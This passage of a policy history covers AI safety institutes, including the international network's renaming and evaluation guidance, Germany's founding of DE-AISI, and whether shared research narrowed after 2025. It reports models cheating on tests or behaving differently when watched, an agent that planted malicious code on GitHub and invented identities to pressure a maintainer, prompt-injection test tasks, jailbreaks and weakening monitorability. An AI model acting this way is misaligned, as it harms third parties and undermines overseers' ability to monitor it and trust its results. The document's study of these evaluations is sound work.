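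The British and American institutes presented the report differently, though the network's new name was neutral enough for both. UK AISI wrote about building trust and supporting confident adoption, while NIST emphasised that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and it promised to keep advocating for American interests.

The fifth meeting took place in India that month. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, the heads of the institutes also discussed how the network should operate in future. The Japanese institute observed that members were moving from exchanging information to sharing specific best practices.

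### The meeting and guidance in Seoul

The members met in Seoul in July 2026, again alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance document. By then the network had an abbreviation, NAAIMES, which UK AISI used in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The abbreviation was not yet firmly established. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, an article for the same series by Canada's industry ministry, ISED, uses "AAIMES Network" at the beginning and "NAAIMES" at the end.

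The guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), is for independent evaluators who run automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It covers the process from choosing a benchmark to finding errors in the results. One section is about "capability elicitation", which means adjusting the instructions and settings to find out what a model can do. Evaluators who make these adjustments on the same questions they use for the final score may get a misleading result. The members therefore recommend exploring with two to five questions and, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final test.

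The document builds on NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which the agency had opened for public comment until 31 March. The two texts use slightly different terms, since NIST calls elicitation "performance optimisation". The members had not fully agreed on measurement vocabulary, even though they shared a name based on measurement.

The NAAIMES guidance leaves out several kinds of test that matter for safety and security: red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards; studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task; and tests of a model's propensities, meaning how likely it is to behave in a certain way. The members explained that new evaluators would probably begin with automated tests and that later documents might cover the other methods, so these exclusions are weak evidence of a smaller agenda. The guidance also omits how to interpret results, which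 is more striking because in 2024 the members had given that as an example of the guidance they intended to develop together.

The guidance treats some familiar safety problems as threats to accurate measurement. Models may cheat by searching for the answers online or by removing tests that they fail. They may also behave differently when they detect an evaluation. The purposes of testing remain broad. The members mention comparing models, assessing the risk of cyber misuse and checking an AI system that selects job applicants.

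Individual members continued to use the word "safety". The Canadian article warns that publishing some test data could "compromise safety" or enable misuse, and recommends that evaluators share methods for defeating safeguards only with trusted bodies, such as the model's developer or members of the network. The article is part of a series with contributions from INESIA, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Safety Unit of the EU's AI Office. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes that Australia contributed to the guidance through its AI Safety Institute.

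The guidance also shows that some of the people involved paid little attention to the British renaming. In the bibliography, NAAIMES lists two of the British institute's articles from 2025 under "UK AI Safety Institute" and one from 2024 under "AI Security Institute", almost the reverse of what the date of the change would suggest. In the introduction, the members adopted the British government's December explanation of the network's own new name, writing that they had "re-focused" on the science behind evaluations. They planned to continue with best practices for testing AI agents.

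## Germany founds an institute for both safety and security, 2026

Germany signed the Seoul statement of May 2024 but had no AI safety institute when Peter Kyle renamed the British one in February 2025. The German government founded its institute in 2026. Germans call it a *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*, and *Sicherheit* means both safety and security. Its English name is the AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). A search found no German government comment on the British or American renaming, so the institute's names and design are the main evidence of how Germany responded.

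### The campaign for a German institute

On 17 March 2025, a month after Kyle's speech, two members of Kira, a German think tank on AI risks, published the appeal *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* ("Why Germany needs an AI Security Institute") in the policy briefing Tagesspiegel Background (Fox and Leicht, 2025). They wrote that Britain had founded the first "AI Security Institute" in 2023, adding in brackets that it had been called the "AI Safety Institute" until February.

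The article could explain the change because it left both names in English. Elsewhere it used *KI-Sicherheitsinstitute* for the whole class of institutes and *KI-Sicherheits-Institut* for the one it called for in Germany, so only the English words showed the difference between safety and security.

"Security" suited the body Fox and Leicht wanted, which would spot new trends in AI early, advise the government on AI and national security, and research AI-supported threats to national security. It would not study AI's effects on society in general or create new rules alongside the EU's AI Act. Fox and Leicht credited the British institute's early success to a narrow focus on national security, much as its chair, Ian Hogarth, had described it in February. Their account gives the explicitness reading some outside support, but they wanted Germany to copy that focus, so they had a reason to emphasise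 it.

They also argued that Germany could not rely on other countries. Expecting Britain or the United States to share critical findings in time might be a "pious hope", and foreign institutes would want a competent German partner before they shared anything. The EU's AI Office could not fill the gap, because it was a regulator with no mandate for national security.

Kira sent the article to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the ministries for digital affairs and the economy, according to Kira's entry in the lobby register of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The entry has the English title "AI Security Institute". It does not list the interior ministry, which later became one of the two ministries responsible for DE-AISI.

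Researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, preferred the word "safety". In DFKI's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), its chief executive, Antonio Krüger, called for a "German AI Safety Institute" to track AI's development and risks and continuously advise the government. The release covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also unreliable AI agents and a finding that doctors became less attentive, and less able to detect tumours, after using AI assistance. In an earlier release on the science news service idw, Krüger had said he saw the greatest danger in faulty AI systems, which could gradually influence society.

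Three DFKI researchers, Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski, developed a detailed plan for a German AI Safety Institute (DAISI) with colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Baum, who sits on the executive board of the research centre CERTAIN, explained in its article *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* that he wanted DAISI to be a "roof with interfaces" to government agencies, companies, science and standards bodies rather than one more isolated centre. The article calls the British body the "AI Security Institute", so CERTAIN evidently knew of the new British name and still used "safety" for the German plan.

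Kira and the DFKI researchers both called for a *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*, but their English names for it reflected different aims. Kira wanted an adviser on national security, while the DFKI researchers had a wider range of harms in mind.

However, the English words did not always reliably indicate an institute's purpose. In *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), another entry in the lobby register, KI Bundesverband, an association of German AI companies, asked for a national "AI Safety Institut". The institute's stated purpose was to prepare Germany for cyberattacks carried out with AI, which is a security purpose. *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), a letter of 7 May in the same register, had already warned that AI models could serve as offensive cyber weapons.

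### The decision in June and the opening in August

The letter's main example was Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that had also alarmed South Korean officials. Tests by the British institute had shown that it could carry out complex attacks on company networks without human help. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) says the model set off a public debate in Germany about possible attacks on the financial system, which brought the proposed institute wider attention.

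On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to found the institute. The council, created in the summer of 2025, brings together ministers and the heads of security agencies under Chancellor Friedrich Merz. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the institute would pool Germany's capacity to analyse modern AI models and their risks. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute's goal was to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany.

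The next day Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, said he wanted some of the world's best specialists to work with the institute, so that it could test models like Mythos without delay. DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* described the institute as modelled on the British one. Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, welcomed the decision because it would put Germany level with countries such as Britain, the United States and France.

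Germany was also keeping a promise it had made more than two years earlier in Seoul. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), who write for the Institute for Law & AI, describe that promise as support for "AI Safety and Security Institutes". The Seoul statement refers only to AI safety, so they applied 2026 terminology to a 2024 text.

The institute officially started work in Berlin on 31 August 2026 without much ceremony, according to the news agency dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). Earlier that month, a ministry spokesperson had said that its core was already operating. For now it is a "virtual" institution that uses the existing capacity of two federal agencies. The digital and interior ministries set it up jointly and call it AISI Deutschland for short, according to Invest in Berlin's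 *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), a summary of the government's announcement.

The government's stated reasons had widened since June. At the opening, the digital ministry pointed to recent AI safety incidents and increasingly concrete risks from losing control of very capable models. It warned of a threat to the economy, society, democracy and the digital environment, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). Alexander Dobrindt, the interior minister, stressed that AI had to remain controllable.

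### One German name and several English ones

Almost all German journalists called the institute the *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* or the longer *Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz*. Writers who gave it an English name disagreed about which one to use.

| Source | English name for DE-AISI | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|
| German government | AI Safety and Security Institute | both |
| Bitkom, June | AI Security Institute | security |
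| KI Bundesverband, June | AI Safety Institut | safety |
| DPA, June | AI safety institute | safety |
| The Decoder, June | AI Safety Institute in the headline, AI Security Institute in the first sentence | one of each |
| Invest in Berlin, September | AI Safety Institute in the headline, AI Safety and Security Institute in the text | safety, then both |
| Wählisch, September | AI Security Institute in the title, AI safety institute in the text | one of each |

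Zinn (2026), in an article on cyber defence for the website deutschland.de, avoided the choice with "AI Institute".

The German name *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* covers both safety and security, but some German journalists added English terms. The technology news site heise online used the German name and "AI Safety" together in the headline of *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026), which it shared with the hashtag "#Security". A picture caption in Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) explained without English terms that the institute would study how reliably an AI system works and how to protect it from attacks and misuse.

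*Sicherheit* can mean either safety or security, depending on the context, but the government's full English name, AI Safety and Security Institute, includes both words. No official explanation of the choice turned up, but using both avoids choosing between Britain's "Security" and the "Safety" that most other partners kept. The full name would normally be shortened to "AISSI", but the government kept the usual "AISI", so one S stands for both words.

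Even people close to the institute sometimes left "safety" out of its name. On 23 September 2026, the AI & Data Summit in Berlin held a panel called *Building a German AI Security Institute*, with speakers from both German agencies that form the institute and from the British institute. The organisers probably chose the title, so it does not show that the speakers preferred "security".

### How two agencies divide *Sicherheit*

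Two agencies form the core of DE-AISI. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is to cover the "security" of advanced AI models and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) their "safety", Pralle and colleagues report. German has one ordinary word for both, so the government relied on the English distinction to divide the work.

The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency. Its German name, *Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik*, contains the word *Sicherheit*, which is "security" in the official English name. On its website, the BSI describes research on particular AI systems, such as those that recognise traffic signs, and on general methods such as deep neural networks. It aims to make AI robust as well as secure, so this research can also serve safety.

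The Bundesnetzagentur is best known for regulating networks such as electricity and telecommunications. Its link to AI safety comes from the EU's AI Act. In July, the agency explained that it coordinates enforcement of the act in Germany and supervises products in sectors that previously had no market authority (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Financial and media regulators remain responsible for AI in their own fields. In March, the digital ministry had told the Bundestag that it was deliberately not creating a new "AI super-authority" (Bundesregierung, *Bulletin Nr. 30-1*, 2026). That preference for existing agencies may also explain why DE-AISI began without a home of its own, but this is an inference.

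Some risks that AI safety institutes usually study fit neither agency well. The last column below is a judgement based on the agencies' usual work, not an official allocation.

| Risk | Safety or security, by intent | Agency with the closest expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a model to break into computers | security | BSI |
| A faulty AI product gives wrong results | safety | Bundesnetzagentur |
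| A terrorist gets help with a pathogen | security | neither |
| A model escapes its operators' control | safety | partly both |

"Security" has a narrower meaning in this arrangement than in Britain. Kyle had also used the word for crime and for weapons, including biological and chemical ones, whereas Germany assigned it to an agency that specialises in computers. Pralle and colleagues list biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, along with loss of control, among the subjects that German policy proposals would add to the institute's work. These additions would make DE-AISI's focus comparable to that of the British institute on which it is modelled.

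Loss of control is harder to classify. As a safety problem it would belong to the Bundesnetzagentur, but a model out of control may behave like a hacker. In July 2026 the British institute gave an AI agent internet access during a test, and the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Wählisch recounts that it also invented identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers. This was an attack for the maintainer but an accident for the British researchers, since nobody had told the agent to do it.

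The German government seems to recognise the overlap. Invest in Berlin describes the two agencies as examining cyber risks and loss of control together. Dobrindt, whose ministry oversees the BSI, spoke about keeping AI controllable, although the BSI has only the "security" half of the work. It is unclear from the accounts of the opening which agency would lead if the two disagreed.

Another difficulty with the arrangement is trust. DE-AISI is not a regulator, but both of its agencies have enforcement powers outside the institute. Pralle and colleagues warn that a company might refuse to show the institute an unreleased model, fearing that the Bundesnetzagentur would use what it learned to ask the European Commission to act against the company. They suggest that the institute should perhaps share only general findings with the two agencies and keep information about individual developers to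 itself.

Wählisch has the opposite worry, that the German institute's research might be technically impressive but change nothing. Because the British institute cannot necessarily make a company act on its findings, he wants Germany to decide in advance who can demand corrective action, and when the institute must involve the BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur or the AI Office. The two proposals are hard to combine, because a company that knows its results may go to a regulator has less reason to volunteer them. An exception for serious and immediate dangers might satisfy both, though companies would want to know exactly what it covered.

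### The dispute over scope

Bitkom made the most detailed case for a narrow institute in its position paper of June 2026, Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*. It wanted DE-AISI to do nothing but research advanced models and report on them to the government. The institute would concentrate on four dangers to national security and sovereignty:

- the ability of models to carry out cyberattacks;
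- misuse in developing weapons of mass destruction;
- loss of control;
- mass manipulation.

Labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics would stay with other bodies. Bitkom also wanted other parts of government to deal with economic competitiveness and new data centres.

Like the British government, Bitkom counted loss of control as "security". It ruled out more social subjects than Kyle had. Although Bitkom supported a narrow remit, it included mass manipulation and so did not limit "security" to computers and weapons.

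Bitkom argued that a clear mission would protect the institute's technical reputation and help it resist political capture. It also said that leading companies had voluntarily given the British institute access to unreleased models because they benefited from its expertise, and that a German institute would have to earn the same trust. Pralle and colleagues add that developers need to know whether they are dealing with a scientific partner or a body that may later move towards regulation.

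Wählisch says the DFKI researchers wanted the institute to cover privacy, ethics and human oversight of AI, as well as the use of AI in employment, health care, public services and law enforcement. He says the choice is between a specialist laboratory for threats from advanced models and a public institution that examines how AI affects people across society.

Bitkom's point about duplication is strong for data protection, which already has its own authorities in Germany, but weaker for effects that no existing authority clearly measures, such as the decline in the doctors' ability to detect tumours. Kyle's similar argument about bias had the same weakness. Bitkom also has an interest in the outcome. Its members include nearly all of the large global technology companies, which would probably prefer an institute that left working conditions and consumer rights alone.

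Cost is a reason for a narrower remit, at least at first. Bitkom asked for at least 100 million euros for the first two years and 75 million a year after that, roughly the British institute's budget. It wanted the government to release the money only as the institute recruited leading experts. With much less, DE-AISI could hardly test models for cyberattacks and weapons while also studying employment, medicine and policing in depth. The DFKI researchers could answer that an institute with a wide remit need not study everything at once.

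The government has not chosen between the two positions. The National Security Council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has since announced a second phase that will expand the institute's capacity and the range of subjects it covers. It is unclear whether the new subjects will include ethics or employment. DE-AISI will assess the opportunities as well as the risks of advanced AI, and pass findings relevant to *Sicherheit* to businesses and civil society. Germany is moving in a different direction from Britain, but it started with a narrower remit.

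It is also undecided which models the institute will examine. Pralle and colleagues argue against limiting it to the general-purpose models that the AI Act treats as a systemic risk. A specialised model trained on genomes might help somebody design a dangerous pathogen.

### Wählisch's warning about a change of government

Wählisch also concluded from the American renaming that a new government can easily change such a body's research priorities, its relations with companies and the risks it focuses on. He accepted that decisions about acceptable risk are political, but argued that scientific findings should not depend on whether they suit the ministry in charge. He recommended stable funding, transparent research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient results.

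Bitkom also feared political interference, but its main remedy was a narrow mandate. The American case only partly supports that remedy. CAISI kept its technical testing, but the Commerce Department also told it to resist foreign regulation, which testing models does not require. A narrow mandate would have to explicitly exclude such tasks, and if the government wrote the mandate by itself, it could later change it.

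Much therefore depends on DE-AISI's permanent legal form. Kira, Bitkom and Pralle and colleagues all favour a limited company owned by the federal government. Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, which has its own law. SPRIND can pay some staff more than comparable federal employees and carry 30% of its annual federal funding into later years. These freedoms would help the institute hire experts, but becoming a company would not by itself make it independent, because the government would be its sole owner, appoint its director and be able to give it instructions. A law that fixed the institute's mandate would offer more protection, because a new government would need parliament's agreement to change the mandate.

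A German government could redirect the institute without renaming it. Ministers could move staff and money between the Bundesnetzagentur's half and the BSI's half, and *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* would still be accurate. Observers would have to follow the institute's budget and published tests to detect such a shift, which is one reason Wählisch's call for transparent priorities matters.

Much about the institute was still undecided or unannounced by early December 2026. In July the government told parliament it could not yet give details of the long-term legal structure, and at the opening in August it did not announce a budget or the number of posts. It had chosen Berlin for the first phase, partly to keep the institute close to the ministries, but left the location of the second phase open. The state of Saarland still hoped to bring the institute to Saarbrücken, where DFKI and CISPA are based.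 When Pralle and colleagues updated their account in October, the legal form was still undecided, and a search found no later decision. The government intends DE-AISI to join the international network and is already exchanging information with the French and British institutes and the EU's AI Office. Until it builds its own capacity, Germany will depend heavily on what those partners choose to share.

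## Whether the shared work became narrower

If the narrowing reading is right and the new names removed subjects from the international agenda, some subjects that the institutes studied before February 2025 should be missing from the work that followed the renamings. If the explicitness reading is right and the names only stated an existing focus, the range of work should be much the same before and after.

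Publications are an imperfect test of these predictions. They show which subjects an institute studies, but not how many people or how much money it devotes to each, so work on a subject could shrink a lot before it disappeared from the publications. An institute may also drop a subject for reasons unrelated to its name. Several new subjects also appeared, which neither reading predicts.

### The network's joint tests

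At the launch in November 2024, the network's members planned joint research and testing, and announced funding for research on synthetic content, such as images and audio made with AI. Their joint tests are the best documented part of this work, and they had published three by July 2025.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Paris test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore and Britain |
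| Also took part | Other members, with advice | Australia, Canada, European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea; some American input | Australia, Canada, European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Subjects | School mathematics, reading comprehension, performance across languages | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, resistance to jailbreaking, cyberattacks | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cyberattacks |

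The three leading institutes ran the pilot to learn how to test a model together, and it had little to do with either safety or security. They used easy public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), their scores for the same mathematics problems at first differed by more than five percentage points. They compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the answers differently. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, almost the same as the American score of 96.4%. On the reading test, the American team gave the model more detailed instructions than the British team did and scored nearly 10 points higher.

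The members presented the second test in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025, two days before Peter Kyle renamed the British institute. They produced 6,000 translated prompts to see whether two open models' safeguards worked equally well in every language. The subjects included jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reported that human reviewers disagreed with the automated graders in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Britain led the cybersecurity part, which included 13,000 prompts from a French test, each run ten times.

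The joint agenda was fairly wide just before the British renaming, since it included privacy and intellectual property, which are not typical national security subjects. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the exercise as a test of how well models "follow safety rules" in different languages. The government kept that description when it updated the page in June 2026, although it now uses the network's new name.

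The agent test is the only one that the members published after the British and American renamings. Fraud and leaks may sound like pure security subjects, but the test also covered accidents, as Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, explain. The researchers gave the agents three kinds of task:

- a user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport;
- a user made an innocent request, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to somebody else;
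- a user made an innocent request that was risky or unclear, such as posting some tweets from a file when one of them contained a password.

Nobody intends harm in the last case, so a leak would be a safety failure by Lin and colleagues' test of intent. The members used such tasks only when checking for leaks, because fraud requires someone who intends to deceive.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the agents a pass rate of only about 40% in English. The best rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with up to 99% in the earlier conversation test. The models and tasks had changed, so the difference is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. Two other AI models judged the results. They disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages.

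The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity part. They varied the settings to see which ones affected the results. Doubling the text an agent could process in one attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no additional successes. The agents also ran into software faults on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the results may have understated their abilities.

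Korean AISI's slides about the network's tests listed harmfulness and bias among the candidate subjects for this exercise, which ran from April to July 2025. The members eventually left bias out. They made that choice within a few months of the British government's decision to exclude bias from its own institute's work, but it is unclear whether the two decisions were connected.

On the whole, the joint tests do not suggest that the shared work became narrower. The members did not return to intellectual property after one test, but they continued to cover privacy, crime and cyberattacks, and to compare languages, after Britain renamed its institute. However, they finished all three tests before they renamed the network in December 2025, and they do not appear to have published a fourth. The tests therefore cannot show what effect the network's new name had.

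The members' writings since then are mixed evidence. In their full report on the agent test, published in January 2026, Seah and colleagues used the new name but still described the exercise as one on "agentic safety". In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced articles by individual members, in which Singapore's institute discussed how to identify the relevant risks when testing a whole AI system, and France's INESIA advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision their results would inform. But neither that introduction nor the UK institute's February 2026 account of the network's work mentions synthetic content, which had been a funded priority at the launch.

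### British research before and after the renaming

In December 2025 UK AISI published a first overview of two years of testing. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the overview covers the main subjects the institute tested before the renaming, such as cyber skills and safeguards, and adds human influence, including persuasion. The institute was able to combine results from before and after the renaming into continuous trends, which would have been difficult if it had changed its main subjects.

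The conclusions were also similar to those that Kyle had announced in Munich, though the models had become more capable. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reported that they now far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, and that all of them could still be jailbroken. UK AISI had tested more than 30 systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described it as an organisation for "AI safety and security research" ten months after it had removed "safety" from its name.

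The institute's work on loss of control grew. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced the institute's May 2026 report, which was based on 25 interviews with experts. The report examined how well three methods of oversight would work as models improved: auditing a model before its release, monitoring it while people use it, and investigating after something has gone wrong.

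UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) returned to the subject of monitoring on 2 December 2026. Developers often use one AI model, the monitor, to watch another, the agent. The monitor reads the agent's actions, and often the reasoning the agent writes down while planning, so that it can stop the agent before it does harm. This works only if the agent's actions and reasoning reveal that it is about to do harm. In tests of unreleased models, the institute's researchers found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

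This is safety research if judged by its intent. The institute also said that "alignment is not solved", and it had been running the Alignment Project, its international research fund, since July 2025.

Research on persuasion also continued. In October 2026, UK AISI's website featured its large experimental study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people. In June the institute had released RealityTest, which tests, in five languages and in both text and speech, whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. UK AISI listed this work under human influence. Persuasion can be a security problem if a hostile state uses it, but a chatbot that lets a lonely person believe it is human may do harm that nobody planned.

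In February 2024 the institute published an experiment on bias in career advice for teenagers from richer and poorer families. It does not appear to have published anything similar since the renaming, and none of the main subjects in its December 2025 overview is about unequal treatment.

### The American centre's work and its silence

After June 2025 the American centre kept its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its listed tasks did not include its earlier work on identifying synthetic content.

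The clearest addition was assessing rival countries' AI. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with American models on performance, cost and security, including how easily users could get around their safeguards. It also measured how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. The comparison served both the centre's older purpose of finding dangerous weaknesses and its newer one of promoting American technology.

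Britain also studied Chinese models, but with a different emphasis. UK AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability becomes available to anyone who can download a model.

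The American centre's work became harder to follow in 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By November it still had no permanent director. One had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

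Without publications, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre has dropped any subjects. The centre still had some contact with its partners. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) listed it among the technical authorities with which the British institute had worked on advanced models.

### Subjects that continued, shrank or disappeared

The table compares work before and after February 2025 for the network and UK AISI, and before and after June 2025 for the American centre. "None found" means there is too little published work to compare. The labels describe the range of subjects, not spending.

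| Subject | Network | UK AISI | American centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Continued | Continued | Continued |
| Biological and chemical misuse | None found | Continued | Continued |
| Safeguards | Continued | Continued | Continued |
| Loss of control | New, but only as a problem for evaluators | Continued and expanded | Unclear |
| Alignment | None found | Continued and expanded | None found |
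| Persuasion | None found | Continued | None found |
| Bias | Considered in 2025 but not tested | Dropped | Reduced |
| Synthetic content | Reduced | New, for images of child sexual abuse | Reduced |
| Privacy and accidental leaks | Continued | None found | None found |
| Intellectual property | Dropped after one test | None found | None found |
| Fraud and other crime | Continued | New | None found |
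| Rival countries' models | None found | New | New |

Two of the judgements are less certain than the rest. The American entry for bias relies partly on the NIST consortium's task group that studies bias only as a problem for intelligence analysts. The network's entry for loss of control refers to its July 2026 guidance, in which the members warned that models may cheat or behave differently when they detect a test.

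### The argument that British policy turned away from safety

Mando Rachovitsa, who teaches human rights law at the University of Nottingham, made the most complete case that the shared work became narrower in a November 2025 article on the law blog Opinio Juris. Rachovitsa credits Britain with much of the international work on AI safety, including the Bletchley summit, the first safety institute and the idea of an international scientific report, but argues that in 2025 Britain took a "sharp turn" to align itself with American priorities.

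Rachovitsa's first piece of evidence is that Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. They then renamed their institutes, which, according to the article, now "focus only on security risks". Rachovitsa also describes a change in vocabulary. UK AISI replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes". NIST told scientists who worked with the American centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of its members.

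The article adds that the United States and Britain proposed a new name for the network, which the other members rejected in July 2025. Kim Myung-joo had not named the countries behind the proposal. Rachovitsa also quotes the South Korean director as saying, in response to the tensions over the new policies, that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". This is the closest a partner institute came to an official objection, and it is much blunter than Kim's slides from autumn 2025.

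The claim that UK AISI studies only security risks is wrong. The institute had launched the Alignment Project four months before the article appeared, and it did further work of this kind, on oversight, in 2026. The article's definitions also count against the claim. Rachovitsa defines AI security as protecting AI systems and infrastructure from outside threats, and AI safety as covering the full range of intended and unintended risks. Under those definitions, testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is safety work, and UK AISI never stopped doing it.

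The article also predicted that the British institute's new research agenda would leave little room for studying human influence. The RealityTest release suggests this was too pessimistic. Rachovitsa wondered whether Britain would now join the network's tests only when they concerned security. Britain led only the cybersecurity part of the agent test, but it had led the same part of the Paris test before the renaming.

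The article's account of the United States is better supported, although it slightly overstates the American withdrawal. Rachovitsa says that the Americans took no part in the Paris test or the agent test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes credited them with input and analysis for the cybersecurity part of the Paris test, but the Australian government left them out of its list of participants, so they probably played a small part. No account of the agent test mentions them, so the United States was absent eight months after helping to lead the pilot.

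### The best evidence for narrowing

Bias research best fits the prediction that the work would narrow. UK AISI had studied bias, the British government announced that the institute would no longer do so, and the research then disappeared from its publications. Kyle's announcement is enough to explain the disappearance. The loss was real but small, for the reason Ian Hogarth gave.

The loss also extended beyond Britain. Japan's institute includes fairness in its definition of AI safety, and Kim has discussed discrimination, so some partners still consider bias part of their subject. Bias was on the members' list of candidates for joint testing, but they did not test for it together in 2025. An institute working alone can study bias in its own language, but it cannot easily find out whether the same model treats people fairly in Korean and unfairly in French. The network's experience of translating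 tests into up to ten languages would have helped.

The change in vocabulary is weaker evidence, because an institute can describe the same research with different words. But a researcher who wants to study unequal outcomes is less likely to apply to an institute that no longer uses the phrase, and critics have less reason to ask what the institute has achieved on the subject. Over several years, even a change made only for presentation could affect whom the institute hires and what it studies.

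### Causes other than the names

The American renaming did not cause the American withdrawal from joint testing, because the withdrawal came first. The United States helped lead the pilot in November 2024, under President Biden. By the Paris test, three weeks after President Trump took office, its role was minor, and the institute kept its old name for almost four more months. The change of government better explains both the withdrawal and the new name.

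A change of government probably mattered less in Britain. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute and Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it, but Labour had been in office for seven months by then without announcing a different remit. The Paris summit may explain the timing and tone of Kyle's speech, but it had little visible effect on the tests, since the network presented its work on privacy and intellectual property in Paris during the same week.

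The British institute has always depended on AI companies for access to unreleased models, which it has no power to demand. UK AISI still advertises its priority access to them when it recruits staff. In an October 2026 article on best practice, it wrote that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. This dependence already existed in 2023, so it cannot explain why the institute dropped bias in 2025. It may help explain why tests of dangerous capabilities have always come first, since companies want expert help with those and may see less benefit in a government study of discrimination by their products. This is an inference, and no company is known to have asked for bias to be left out.

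The incidents of 2026 pushed the agenda in the other direction, towards loss of control. One occurred during a UK AISI cyber test, when agents with internet access acted against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests and resumed most of its work at the end of September. By then it had restricted the agents' internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. These security measures followed a safety failure, which shows how hard it is to separate the two subjects in practice.

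The incidents explain at most part of the institute's interest in oversight, because it published its first report on the subject in May, before the agents' attack. But they seem to have made politicians more interested in oversight. ABC News links President Trump's September request for "tremendous self-policing" by AI companies to alarming reports of systems escaping their makers' control. His administration has not said how it will check whether the companies comply.

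A name can also change without affecting the work. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US State Department ordered its staff to use "super intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and official titles. The order followed from the president's choice of words and gave diplomats no new subject to discuss. The latest renaming of the American centre did not change its tasks much either.

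### Britain's call for human control in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

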